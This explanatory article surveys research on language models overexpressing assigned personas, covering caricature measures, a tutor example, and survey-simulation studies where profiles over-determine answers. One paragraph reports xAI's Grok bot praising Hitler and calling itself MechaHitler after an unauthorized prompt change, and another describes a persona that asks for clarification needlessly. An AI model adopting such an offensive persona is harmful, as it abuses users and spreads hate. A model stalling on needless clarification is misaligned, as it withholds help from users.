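# How language models overexpress newly assigned personas

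## What it means to overexpress an assigned persona

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Most people meet one as a chatbot that is consistently polite, even-tempered and eager to help. Anyone who writes instructions for the model can change that manner in a few sentences, turning the chatbot into a fictional detective, a cardiologist, a retired voter from Ohio or an adviser with a list of principles. Such text is called an identity instruction, and the consistent set of traits, views and manners that the model then shows across its replies is called a persona.

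A model overexpresses an assigned persona when it shows a trait more strongly, more often or in more situations than the persona's description or the task calls for. "Overexpression" is not an established term, but researchers have studied parts of the problem under other names, including caricature, over-personalization and trait interference.

### A tutor, a train and a proof

Suppose a company builds a study app and gives its model this description: "You are Isla, a tutor. You are curious, you spent ten years at sea, and you value first principles." The app also has access to a train timetable. A student asks when the next train leaves for York, and later asks for help proving that the square root of 2 is irrational. Here are two ways the model might answer each request.

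| Request | Integrated reply | Overexpressed reply |
|---|---|---|
| The train | "14:10 from platform 3. The next one after that is 14:40." | "Ahoy! Before we chart a course for York, let's go back to first principles: what is a timetable, really? Your vessel departs at 14:10." |
| The proof | "Start with what 'rational' means. If √2 were rational, you could write it as a/b with no common factor. Square both sides. What does that tell you about a?" | "Ahoy! What a bottomless, magnificent question! As someone who values first principles, I can't let us touch √2 until we've settled what a number is. Cast off!" |

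The integrated reply about the proof reflects Isla's traits without mentioning her. It applies her regard for first principles by starting from a definition, and it leaves the next step to the student, as a tutor would. The integrated reply about the train rightly shows none of her traits, because none of them is relevant to a departure time. If the student had asked how sailors found their latitude before satellites, a mention of her ten years at sea would have been welcome.

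Four separate things go wrong in the right-hand column.

One form of overexpression is too much intensity. First principles belong in a proof, but a model asked to play a tutor who values them overdoes the trait if it cannot begin until someone has defined "number". *CoMPosT*, a 2023 study of simulated people, describes part of this problem as caricature. *PersonaArena* (2026), a simulation for testing role-play, includes a case in which a supermarket owner, Henry Long, discusses tyres in a service waiting room. The evaluator complained that his language had become abstract and literary, when a pragmatic man would have talked about the tyres. A much uglier case became public in July 2025, when xAI's @grok bot on X praised Hitler and began calling itself MechaHitler. xAI blamed an unauthorized change that had added instructions such as not being afraid to offend the politically correct. Understanding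 AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* interprets the episode as the bot adopting a cartoonishly evil persona instead of a mainstream conservative one, and adds that attention from X users, whose posts the bot could read, plausibly pushed it further.

Applying a persona too widely is a different fault from expressing it too strongly. The question "what is a timetable, really?" would be a fault however mildly the model expressed it, because the request left no room for it. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of error in simulated users, which companies use to test recommendation systems. One trait in the profile should affect only how long the simulated user keeps browsing, but it also affects what that user likes.

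Repetition is easy to miss because a single "Ahoy!" might charm the student, but it becomes a problem when the word opens every reply. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) describes this repetition in simulated customers whose descriptions set a rate for each habit of speech, from none to high. The models often used a habit more when its assigned rate was higher, but some still reduced politeness to a recurring "Thank you so much!" and hesitation to an "um" at the start of the sentence.

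A model can also overexpress a persona by naming a trait instead of acting on it. Deleting "As someone who values first principles" from a reply about mathematics removes none of the mathematics. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer on behalf of different people, tries to prevent this in its prompt for writing users' messages. The prompt tells the model to show education, patience and budget through how the person writes, and never to use labels such as "I am risk-averse".

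These faults often occur together, but they need different checks. A reader can spot excess intensity, or a model naming its own trait, in a single reply. Scope errors show up only in replies to requests where the trait should have no effect, and a reader has to compare several replies to find repetition.

### The opposite faults

A model can also ignore the persona. In the example, it would print the whole textbook proof under tidy headings, as it would for anyone. Konnelly and colleagues measured something close to this by checking whether two conversations by the same simulated customer resembled each other more than two by different customers. A score of 0.5 means the personas are indistinguishable. When the descriptions consisted of adjectives, motives and sample phrases, the nine models they tested in text scored between 0.40 and 0.57.

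Drift is the other fault opposite to overexpression. The model starts in character but slides back towards its usual manner. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports this in dialogues of more than a hundred rounds.

A reply can overexpress one part of a persona and neglect another. If a model assigned the persona of a sailor who tutors shouts "Ahoy!" and then writes out the full proof, it has overexpressed the sailor and ignored the tutor. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *ANIMASK* when they interviewed characters inside simulated stories and compared their choices with those the same model made without the persona. The personas were present in the interviews, but where the persona and the default differed, the model tended to hold back when the character would have pressed on. A strongly expressed persona is therefore poor evidence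 that the model will choose as the character would.

### How an identity reaches a model

The first stage of training produces a base model, which has no fixed character and imitates whatever text comes before. Given only a question about the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI did this in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, using chat sessions that people had written. OpenAI then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's answers and applied reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for each answer it produces and shifts towards the kinds that receive higher rewards.

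Training gives a chat model a default persona, the assistant, which it shows when nobody has assigned another. Any newly assigned persona therefore competes with habits the model already has.

Most identity instructions reach the model through the system prompt, text that it receives before the user's first message and that the user usually cannot see. ChatGPT's early system prompt opened by describing "Assistant" as a large language model trained by OpenAI. In January 2023, OpenAI changed the opening to "You are ChatGPT". OpenAI now uses "system messages" for its own instructions and "developer messages" for those from whoever builds the app, but people commonly call both the "system prompt".

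Role-play applications often define a persona with a character card, a short profile that includes a name, a backstory, a list of traits and some sample lines. One such profile, tested by Konnelly and colleagues, describes an "Anxious Inquirer" as hesitant, repetitive, apologetic and in search of reassurance. It also includes sample phrases, such as a worried question about whether this is the right button to click. A card like this describes the character's traits but doesn't specify how strongly each should appear in a given message, so the model has to infer that.

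A judge model is a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. Researchers can use one to grade thousands of replies, but the judge's errors affect the scores. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. Researchers can read these numbers, and they can also alter them to see how the output changes, which is called steering.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies the internal pattern that tracks how assistant-like a model is being. The researchers told Google's Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge who follows legal precedent. Without steering, it introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI emulating a judge. When they steered its activations away from the assistant, it said, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". The first response kept some distance from the role and the second spoke as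 a symbol of justice, so neither sounded much like a judge.

### A score for persona expression

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, give a compact notation for how strongly a persona shows. Their aim was to remove unwanted personas from a model, but the measure works for any trait:

$$E_p(\theta; c, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}\big[s_p(x, y)\big]$$

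Here *p* is the persona or trait, *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *c* is the system prompt and *x* is the user's question. The model's answers can vary, so *π* gives the probability of each possible reply *y*. The function *s* scores a reply from 0, where the trait is absent, to 1, where it is fully expressed. *E* is the average score over the replies to one question under one system prompt. If Isla's model answers the train question four times and its replies score 0.75, 0.5, 0.75 and 0 for seafaring, the estimate of this average is 0.5.

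Li and colleagues had a judge model score each reply from 0 to 4. A 1 means the reply contains a single isolated or ambiguous cue, and a 4 means the whole reply is organized around the persona. The judge also received a list of things not to count, such as brevity and disagreement when scoring impoliteness. A fair score for seafaring would need a similar list, so that a reply about tides did not count merely for mentioning water.

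Overexpression needs one more quantity, which Li and colleagues had no reason to define: the level that the question calls for. Write it as *r*, which depends on the same system prompt and question. The model overexpresses the trait when

$$E_p(\theta; c, x) > r_p(c, x)$$

and underexpresses it when the inequality runs the other way. For seafaring and the train, *r* is 0, so an average of 0.5 is all excess. For first principles and the proof, *r* is well above 0, and the same 0.5 might be exactly right.

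The notation has two limits. Li and colleagues tested their personas only on questions that offer an opportunity to express them, but a test for scope errors must include questions that offer none. Also, *s* is scored one reply at a time, so fifty replies that all begin with "Ahoy!" can each get a modest score, and repetition has to be counted separately.

### Who decides what the question calls for

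In a deployed product, the people who give the instructions set *r*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives priority to OpenAI's own rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and last a set of defaults that context alone can override. Under this ranking, the study app's makers create Isla and decide roughly how she sounds. A student may ask her to drop or double the nautical talk unless the makers have ruled that out. If nobody has specified the right level, the model has to infer it from the request, and "you spent ten years at sea" doesn't indicate how often to mention that.

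A model can overexpress a persona even when the persona's description sounds complete. *R²A* (2026) describes an "accountable professional" persona whose principles each have two halves, such as asking for clarification when vital information is missing and answering directly when it is not. A model that follows only the first half of this principle will ask for clarification even when it already has the information it needs. One fixed prompt containing the persona improved results on some tasks, barely changed others and made several worse.

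Sometimes *r* is very high. A comedy sketch may need a sailor who can speak only of the sea, and a villain in a game is supposed to gloat. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. The overexpressed replies in the table would suit a parody of a tutor. "Overexpression" therefore describes a distance from what someone asked for and isn't a criticism of flamboyant characters.

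In an experiment, the researchers decide how much persona expression is too much, usually through the criteria they give the judge, and those criteria are least reliable for tone. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a judge model with three human annotators and found high agreement on expert depth but low agreement on whether a reply's register suited the role.

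### What kinds of evidence exist

The obvious way to test for overexpression is to give a model an invented identity, ask it a mix of questions, and compare its answers with a standard set in advance for how much of each trait each answer should show. Few direct tests of this kind exist.

Ji and colleagues come fairly close to measuring overexpression. They took real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role and a task, and ran each task with and without the role on eight models. In one pair, the prompts asked about sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries and differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist". With the phrase, the model chose methods suited to rare cases and warned that the usual fluids can harm a patient with a brain injury, so the role affected the substance of the answer. Yet across the whole set, adding a role cut strict compliance with checkable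 instructions, such as word limits and forbidden words, by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. The loss fell mainly on rules about the body of the text, and longer answers did not explain it. The role seems to make models neglect other things the user asked for, but the researchers did not score the strength of the role against a proper level, so calling this overexpression is an inference.

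Most of the remaining evidence is less directly relevant. Studies of simulated survey respondents and customers use assigned profiles, and researchers can sometimes compare the output with real people, but the model's whole task is to portray the profile, whereas Isla also has to look up trains. Role-play benchmarks tend to use famous characters, whom the model may know from its training text as well as from the description.

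Research on personalization records behaviour closer to the tutor's, although the set-up is less similar because the profile describes the user rather than the model. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists failures that closely match three of the tutor's: bringing up a user's interests too often, announcing them with a phrase like "I know you like X", and inserting them into requests that do not need them. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that prefaced a basic finance explanation with the user's background as a retired police officer. These findings apply to assigned identities only if models handle a profile in the prompt in much the same way whether it describes the user or the model, which is plausible but largely untested.

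Studies of instruction following are relevant to why a model applies part of a persona description where it doesn't belong, and developers' accounts of training show how a style can become a habit when training rewards it. Interpretability research can show that a trait corresponds to a pattern in a model's activations and that changing the pattern changes the output. It does not yet predict how strongly a model will express a newly written description.

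## How exaggeration is measured in written role-play

Researchers can compare a model's answers to a multiple-choice survey with those of real respondents. Free text is harder to check because there is no list of the right things for a conservative or an 80-year-old to write about holidays. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes comparing what a model writes as a persona on a topic with what the same model writes when the prompt leaves out either the persona or the topic. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, which the paper uses to describe a simulation.

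### Two conditions for a caricature

The definition of caricature comes from David Perkins, who wrote about the subject in 1975, and it requires both individuation and exaggeration. Individuation means that the text differs recognisably from what the model would write for an unspecified person. Exaggeration means that the text plays up the persona's distinguishing features at the expense of a meaningful response to the topic. Both are needed because a portrait that distorts everything no longer resembles its subject, while a text that merely differs from the default may be fair, since people of different ages and politics hold different opinions.

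GPT-4's online comments about how to read guitar music show the contrast. Writing as a man, the model kept to the topic and thanked a guide's author for the clear steps and examples. Writing as a nonbinary person, it instead described "a really empowering journey" beyond the limits of gender and praised guitarists for being accepting.

### How the score works

Suppose the persona is a nonbinary person and the topic is how to dress for a funeral. The method needs three sets of texts, and Cheng and colleagues generated 100 for each:

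- The target texts come from a prompt with both parts, in which a nonbinary person posts a comment on how to dress for a funeral.
- The default-persona texts come from the same prompt with "a person" in place of the persona.
- The default-topic texts come from a prompt in which a nonbinary person posts a comment and the topic is missing.

The test for individuation checks whether a classifier can tell the target texts from the default-persona texts. A separate model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the embeddings and then had it sort the remaining 20% into the two sets. If its accuracy is 0.5, which is no better than chance, the persona has made no detectable difference, so the text can't be a caricature and the procedure stops.

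If the classifier succeeds, the next step is to find out what the difference consists of. A statistical test picks out the words that distinguish the default-topic texts from the default-persona texts. For this pair, the persona's words included "gender", "identity", "binary" and "society", and the topic's words included "funeral", "family", "black" and "deceased". Each word gets its own embedding, averaged over the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the average of the topic words from the average of the persona words gives an axis:

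$$\text{axis} = \bar{u}_{\text{persona}} - \bar{u}_{\text{topic}}$$

Here *ū* is the average embedding of a set of words, with each word weighted equally regardless of how often it occurs. The axis points from funerals towards gender identity.

Cosine similarity measures how closely a text's embedding lines up with that arrow, from −1 (the opposite direction) to 1 (the same direction). Write *a* for the average cosine of a set of texts, with subscripts for what the prompt contained. The exaggeration score is

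$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{a_{p,t} - a_{t}}{a_{p} - a_{t}}$$

Take some invented cosines: −0.20 for the default-persona texts, 0.30 for the texts without a topic, and 0.15 for the target texts. The score is then

$$\frac{0.15 - (-0.20)}{0.30 - (-0.20)} = \frac{0.35}{0.50} = 0.70$$

On this axis, the target texts are 70% of the way from the model's ordinary comments on funeral clothes to what it writes as a nonbinary person when given no particular topic. This doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are about gender or that the persona is 70% too strong.

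### What GPT-4 exaggerated

Cheng and colleagues ran the method on GPT-4, then the state of the art, because older and open-source models wrote unrealistic comments. They used 15 personas: five races or ethnicities, three genders, three political ideologies, three ages and the neutral "person". For the forum comments, they chose 30 pairs of topics, each with a general and a specific version. Half the pairs came from the how-to site WikiHow and were mostly uncontroversial. The other half came from ProCon.org, which lists public controversies; one pair was "abortion" and whether it should be legal. In a second format, which imitated an interview, the model received a one-line description of its persona and answered 30 contentious questions from Pew Research surveys, with the multiple-choice options removed.

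The classifier distinguished every persona from the default at better than chance. "Man" and "woman" were the hardest to detect in the forum comments. In the interviews, accuracy was above 0.95 for every persona, so the personas could not be ranked by difficulty.

General, uncontroversial topics produced the most exaggeration, led by health, philosophy and religion, education, relationships, and finance. Specific topics produced much less. Exaggeration also fell as the researchers narrowed one topic in five stages, from "health" to a question about the best thing someone had done for their mental health during a very dark period. A broad topic leaves the content of the comment open, and the persona is the most distinctive material in the prompt.

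The nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest forum scores. The highest scorers in the interviews were similar, except that the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona. The man and woman personas scored lowest, and the Asian persona also scored fairly low. Swapping the topics between the two formats largely preserved this pattern, so the format alone doesn't explain it.

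The size of these effects is less certain than their direction, because some of the pattern may come from how the score works. The conservative and liberal personas showed the widest gap between uncontroversial and controversial topics. A conservative's comment on skincare stands out if it mentions limited government. In a comment on the minimum wage, much of that vocabulary comes with the topic, and words that both sides use don't help define either end of the axis. Lower scores on controversial topics could therefore reflect shared vocabulary as well as less exaggeration by the model.

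### Where the score goes wrong

The exaggeration measure fails most clearly on the "woman" persona, a failure that Cheng and colleagues report themselves. When given no topic, GPT-4 had the woman praise her new vacuum cleaner. The simulated women's texts contained this and other stereotypes, but they scored low on exaggeration.

The lists of distinguishing words suggest why. With no topic to discuss, the model had written product reviews, so the woman's words in one pairing included "vacuum", "suction" and "skin", and the man's in another included "laptop" and "battery". A woman's comment about holiday traditions would score highly only if it resembled a vacuum-cleaner review, however many other clichés it contained. Similarly, the words for a 40-year-old included "hello", "cheers" and "forward", as in a newcomer's first post on a forum, so the age scores partly measure how much a comment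 sounds like an introduction.

Directly counting stereotyped words avoids this problem. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports the share of personas whose self-descriptions contain words from a known stereotype, such as "resilience" and "strength" for Black personas. Signalling the group through a name, or using an interview format, consistently lowered the shares for the stereotypes the paper compared. However, this method misses any stereotype that isn't already listed.

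A deeper problem is that the score treats the persona and the topic as opposites. Isla, the seafaring tutor, would probably score higher if she drew on her ten years at sea to explain how sailors found their latitude, even though her past is relevant there. If she refused to start a proof until someone had defined "number", her score might hardly move, because she would still be talking about mathematics. The method detects a persona that crowds out the subject, but it is poorly suited to detecting one that stays on the subject and overdoes its manner.

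There is also little evidence that the score tracks what readers would call exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues checked that each distinguishing word was closer to its own end of the axis than to the other, and they inspected the word lists by eye, but they did not ask people whether the high-scoring texts seemed more exaggerated. In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the test within a larger framework for simulations and came close to the original results, with an average error of 0.06, compared with 0.23 for a baseline. This makes a coding mistake less likely, but the rebuilt test would share any flaw in the original design.

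### Revisions and newer models

Models often announce their persona with a phrase such as "As a politically conservative individual", which a classifier can use to identify the persona even if the rest of the text is generic. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, removed these announcements before testing for individuation. Accuracy averaged 0.62 to 0.66, well below most of the GPT-4 figures. They also used different models and much shorter texts, so removing the announcements may explain only part of the difference.

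Liu and colleagues also tested the original work's suggestion that richer personas might reduce caricature. They paired a demographic group with an opinion that was either typical or unusual for it, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. Average exaggeration was 0.146 for the typical pairs and 0.114 for the unusual ones. However, these averages include only statements that expressed the assigned opinion. With unusual pairs, models more often failed to express that opinion, and sometimes gave the group's stereotypical view instead. The improvement is therefore smaller than it looks, and may not be real.

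Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, applied the measure to newer models. They collected 197 historical events from 2000 to 2025 and gave each one two personas, one directly affected and one at a distance. For a gold mine collapse in Afghanistan, these were a survivor and a government official. GPT-4o's texts were easy to tell from its neutral accounts, with accuracies of 92.3% for the direct personas and 94.9% for the indirect ones. All three models gave the direct personas higher exaggeration scores:

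| Model | Directly affected | Indirectly affected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.458 | 0.384 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.488 | 0.404 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.497 | 0.391 |

The gap is consistent, but calling it caricature goes too far. The survivor describes losing friends and escaping through a collapsing tunnel, which are natural topics for a survivor. The persona's name, "Survivor of the Mine Collapse", also mentions the event, so a prompt that gives only the persona still supplies the topic. The axis may therefore mainly measure whether a text is first-hand testimony or neutral summary, rather than whether the testimony is overdone. Lamia and colleagues acknowledge that the score can fail to distinguish expressive writing from exaggeration, and leave human evaluation to future work.

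The table can't be used to rank the models either. The method defines both ends of the scale from a model's own outputs, so Gemini's 0.497 and GPT-4o's 0.458 aren't comparable. The figures also don't show whether models have improved since 2023, because the personas, topics and prompts all changed. All three models are now well behind the frontier, and the GPT-4 results are mainly of historical interest. More recent work has moved on to other measures. For example, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) cites the framework as a starting point but studies how caricatured agents polarize a simulated social network.

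### The missing human baseline

A score of 0 means that a text is no closer to the persona's end of the axis than the comments the model writes as "a person". Such a text may still not resemble what a real member of the group would write. The model's "person" isn't neutral either. Cheng and colleagues point out that such defaults tend to be Western, white and masculine. In the notation of the previous section, the method estimates how strongly a persona shows but has no independent value for *r*, the level that the prompt calls for.

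Human writing can serve as a baseline for measuring exaggeration. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's open-ended interpretations of the same material with those of persona-prompted models. People's answers were varied and often idiosyncratic, and their demographics only weakly predicted what they wrote. The models' stereotypes differed from the human pattern in both content and strength. If this holds for other kinds of writing, a comment about guitar music should probably show almost no sign of the writer's demographics.

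In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) compared models with 1,186 individual users who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election. Six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families replied to the same posts those users had replied to. One prompt gave only a score for the user's political leaning, and the other gave the user's name, bio and 30 past posts.

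About 87% of the human replies had no emoji and 96% had no hashtag. With the fuller prompt, DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as the real users did, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 up to 10 to 15 times as often. These replies were political answers to political posts, so the model could exaggerate while staying on topic. However, the models used #oldmantrump slightly less often than people did. Some caution is also warranted with the largest ratios, because a few extra uses of a symbol that people rarely use can produce a high ratio.

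Giving the model more information about the user did not stop the exaggeration. When DeepSeek imitated politically neutral users, 71% of its replies were neutral under the short prompt and only 13% under the fuller one. Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to how the models were trained, but the prompts could also explain it. The instructions told the model to let the bio guide its tone and priorities. The 30 sample posts all came from a collection about the election, so the model may reasonably have inferred that the user talked about little besides politics.

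Counting emojis and hashtags also measures only surface features of a persona. Survey answers allow a closer comparison of opinions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) calls a simulated population a "caricature" when its members' profiles predict their views far more tightly than real people's profiles predict theirs.

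## When the assigned profile decides the answer

Unlike the CoMPosT test, survey questions with fixed options come with answers from real people, which show how strongly a profile should affect the answer. Researchers can compare how well a set of attributes predicts those answers with how well it predicts the answers of a model playing the same people. If the profile predicts the model's answers far better, it over-determines them. The model may also lose the variation found among real people who share a profile, which is known as flattening.

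A model can easily exaggerate the differences between groups and erase the differences within them at the same time. Suppose 100 city-dwellers and 100 villagers rate a ban on cars in city centres from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). The real city-dwellers average 3.3 and the real villagers 2.7, and both groups include people at each end of the scale. A model playing the same 200 people gives a 4 for every city-dweller and a 2 for every villager. The gap between the groups has grown from 0.6 points to 2 and the variation within each group has disappeared, although the overall average is still 3.

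The variance of the answers, which is their average squared distance from the mean, splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid g]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid g)\big]$$

Here *Y* is an answer and *g* is the group the person belongs to. The first term on the right measures how far apart the groups' averages are, and the second measures the average variation inside a group. If the real answers have a variance of 1.2 within each group, the total is 0.09 + 1.2 = 1.29, and group membership explains 7% of it. The model's total is 1 + 0 = 1, and group membership explains all of it. The model's total is less than a quarter below the real one, so a researcher who checked only the average and the overall spread would see little wrong.

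### How much one attribute explains

*When Synthetic Users Fail* applies this calculation to two real surveys, the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, with four models from the Claude and Llama families. One American question asks whether it is much better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman looks after the home and family. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's answers, but 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in the people who run banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation and up to about 67% of the simulated variation.

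Those are the most extreme cases. When the models were prompted to give a single answer, the median excess across all combinations of question and attribute was between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model and the survey. The excess was nearly always positive, though, and a second measure that treats the answers as unordered categories gave the same overall result. In both model families and both surveys, the larger model had the higher median excess under this prompt.

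A model would make both errors if it gave each person the most likely answer for their group. Suppose 55% of city-dwellers and 45% of villagers support the car ban. The model would have every city-dweller in favour and every villager against, so a gap of 10 percentage points would become 100 and the minority in each group would disappear. This is a sensible way to guess one stranger's opinion, but it badly distorts a simulated population. The single-answer prompt in *When Synthetic Users Fail* encouraged this approach by telling the model to predict how one specific person would answer from the profile alone. However, over-determination persisted with a second prompt that asked for the probability of each option.

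The study also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the American questions, the best models only tied with the table, which was right 59% of the time. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. So the models treated the profile as decisive but were often wrong about what it implied.

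The models sometimes produced a division where hardly any exists. When people are asked whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, the shares at the high end of the scale differ by no more than 5 percentage points between education levels. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, they differed by 74 points.

### Fourteen thousand matched respondents

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave models personas much fuller than a single attribute such as political views. They drew 500 respondents from each of the 28 countries in the European Social Survey and turned each person's answers into a persona. Each persona listed 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts such as age, health and how well they manage on their income, and 21 personal values. Each value had a label and a rating, such as "Following traditions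 and customs: Somewhat like me".

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each of the 14,000 people. Each question was a separate call, so neither model could look back at earlier answers to stay consistent. The personas left out the real people's answers to these questions, which the survey had recorded.

Two respondents are unlikely to share all 31 attributes, so Suchecki and Florès could not directly compare people with identical profiles. They instead used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each attribute shifts the expected answer. They fitted it on four fifths of the respondents, predicted the answers of the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had a prediction for everyone. They did this separately for the people's answers and for each model's answers.

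The profile predicted 19.2% of the variance in people's answers, 69.5% in Gemini's and 73.1% in GPT-5-mini's. These percentages could mislead on their own, because a large share of the variance can be a small amount when a model's answers hardly vary. Suchecki and Florès therefore also expressed everything in units of human variance, where 1 is the total variance in real people's answers to the same question.

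| Average over 15 questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Share of own variance that the profile predicts | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Variance that the profile predicts, in human units | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left within a profile, in human units | 0.808 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The last row follows from the first two. The profile leaves 1 − 0.695 = 0.305 of Gemini's variance unexplained, and 0.305 × 0.872 is about 0.27. For GPT-5-mini, 0.269 × 0.615 is about 0.17. Suchecki and Florès calculate this for each question before averaging, so the figures in the table are slightly lower, at 0.255 and 0.147. Either way, Gemini's answers show about a third of the variation found among real people with the same profile, and GPT-5-mini's show about a fifth. The profile produces 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers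 as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. The models therefore exaggerate the differences between profiles and flatten the differences within them, as in the example of the car ban.

Part of the human 0.808 is noise, because people misread questions, answer in a hurry and change their minds. A good simulation doesn't need to reproduce all of that, but noise can't account for much of the gap. For the typical question, people would be as predictable as GPT-5-mini only if more than three quarters of the variation in their answers were error.

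The averages also hide large differences between questions. When asked whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, the models varied more than people did, and the variation from the profile alone (1.22 in both models) exceeded the total variation among real respondents. When asked about their interest in politics, the models varied less than people did, and the differences between profiles shrank too. Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80% of its respondents and GPT-5-mini for 89%, compared with 33% of the real people. A fifth of the real people said they were not at all interested, an answer the models almost never gave.

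### A typical answer for the profile

Suchecki and Florès argue that a model simulating a survey respondent behaves more like an outsider judging what someone of that description would probably say. Most work on simulated respondents instead treats the model as if it picked one person at random from everyone who fits the description. To test their view, they estimated the expected answer for each profile from the regression on human data. The simulated respondents were more typical of their profiles than the real people were, in that Gemini's answers correlated with the expected answers at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the people's.

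The models also predicted individuals' answers poorly. The correlation between a model's answer and the answer of the person it was playing was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The regression reached 0.44 using the same 31 attributes, so the profiles contained more information about each person than the models extracted, even though the models relied on them so heavily.

The models seem to have relied on the wrong parts of the profile. A respondent's country accounted for about a third of what the profile could predict about real people's answers, but only 9% for GPT-5-mini. Personal values accounted for 37% in people, 53% in Gemini and 70% in GPT-5-mini. The dominant attribute was often the one worded most like the question. For how far people feel personally responsible for reducing climate change, the rating for "Caring for nature and the environment" made up 25% of the predictable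 part of people's answers and 62% of GPT-5-mini's. For whether the government should reduce differences in income, the rating for equal treatment and opportunities made up 14% in people and 67% in GPT-5-mini.

A real person can care a great deal about equality and still distrust the government to redistribute income, and whether they do depends partly on where they live. A model that infers support for redistribution directly from "equality: very much like me" makes the simulated person more coherent than real people usually are. Across the 15 questions, the models' answers varied along only about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real respondents. Knowing some of a simulated person's opinions therefore tells you much more about the rest than it would for a real person.

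The prompt's design may have made this worse. The 21 values always came last, immediately before the question, and Suchecki and Florès did not test another order. The prompt also described the respondent as a consumer, although most of the questions were about politics and society. Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples, but the findings do not make a strong case for using them.

### Withholding the strongest cues

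A regression shows which attributes predict an answer, but an attribute might predict it only because it is correlated with another one. For each question, Suchecki and Florès therefore removed the three attributes that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers and asked the model again as 1,000 of the respondents, giving it only the other 28 attributes. In one version they deleted the three lines from the prompt. In another they kept the lines but replaced the ratings with "not recorded", to check that any change was not caused by the prompt being shorter.

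The variance that the profile predicted fell by about half, from 0.427 to 0.230 with the lines deleted and to 0.219 with the ratings blanked out. More than half of the answers changed. About 30% of answers differ when the same model receives an identical prompt twice, so some of the changes are random, but the rest show that the model depended on those lines.

When GPT-5-mini lost the most relevant facts about each person, its answers bunched together, and the share that fell on the most common option rose from 45% to 55%. A careful human judge should become less sure what each person thinks, and guesses about many such people should spread out. The 28 remaining attributes also predicted the model's answers more strongly than they had when it could see the full profile (0.230 against 0.184), so the model was giving them extra weight. In an earlier run that removed only the top attribute,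 the second-ranked one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions.

The effect of deleting the lines on income, health and occupation depended on the question. GPT-5-mini was left with little basis for judging how satisfied someone was with life, and it gave nearly everyone similar answers. On whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, the profile predicted more of the variance in answers after the deletion than before, and a liking for new and different things became the best predictor. Removing the cue that a model overuses can therefore leave it giving nearly uniform answers or relying on another cue, and neither restores the lost human variation.

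Asking the model repeatedly doesn't restore the missing variation either. When GPT-5-mini answered three times as each of another 1,000 respondents, the differences between its repeated answers amounted to only 12% of the variation that people show within a profile. A model that answers 6 and then 7 also doesn't reproduce the consistent disagreement that two people with the same profile may have for years.

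### The average patient

An identity instruction is often little more than a label. Developers tell models to play patients with depression so that trainee clinicians can practise on them, and *The Average Patient* (2026) tests how 17 models interpret such labels. It mainly uses the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on nine symptoms of depression, including poor sleep, tiredness, low mood and trouble concentrating. The respondent scores how often each symptom occurred in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals range from 0 to 27.

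Under the average-patient hypothesis, a model that knows only a patient's condition and its severity gives every symptom whatever score is typical for that label. If *s* is the stated severity and *ℓₖ(s)* is the typical level of symptom *k*, the total should be close to

$$T \approx \sum_{k=1}^{9} \ell_k(s)$$

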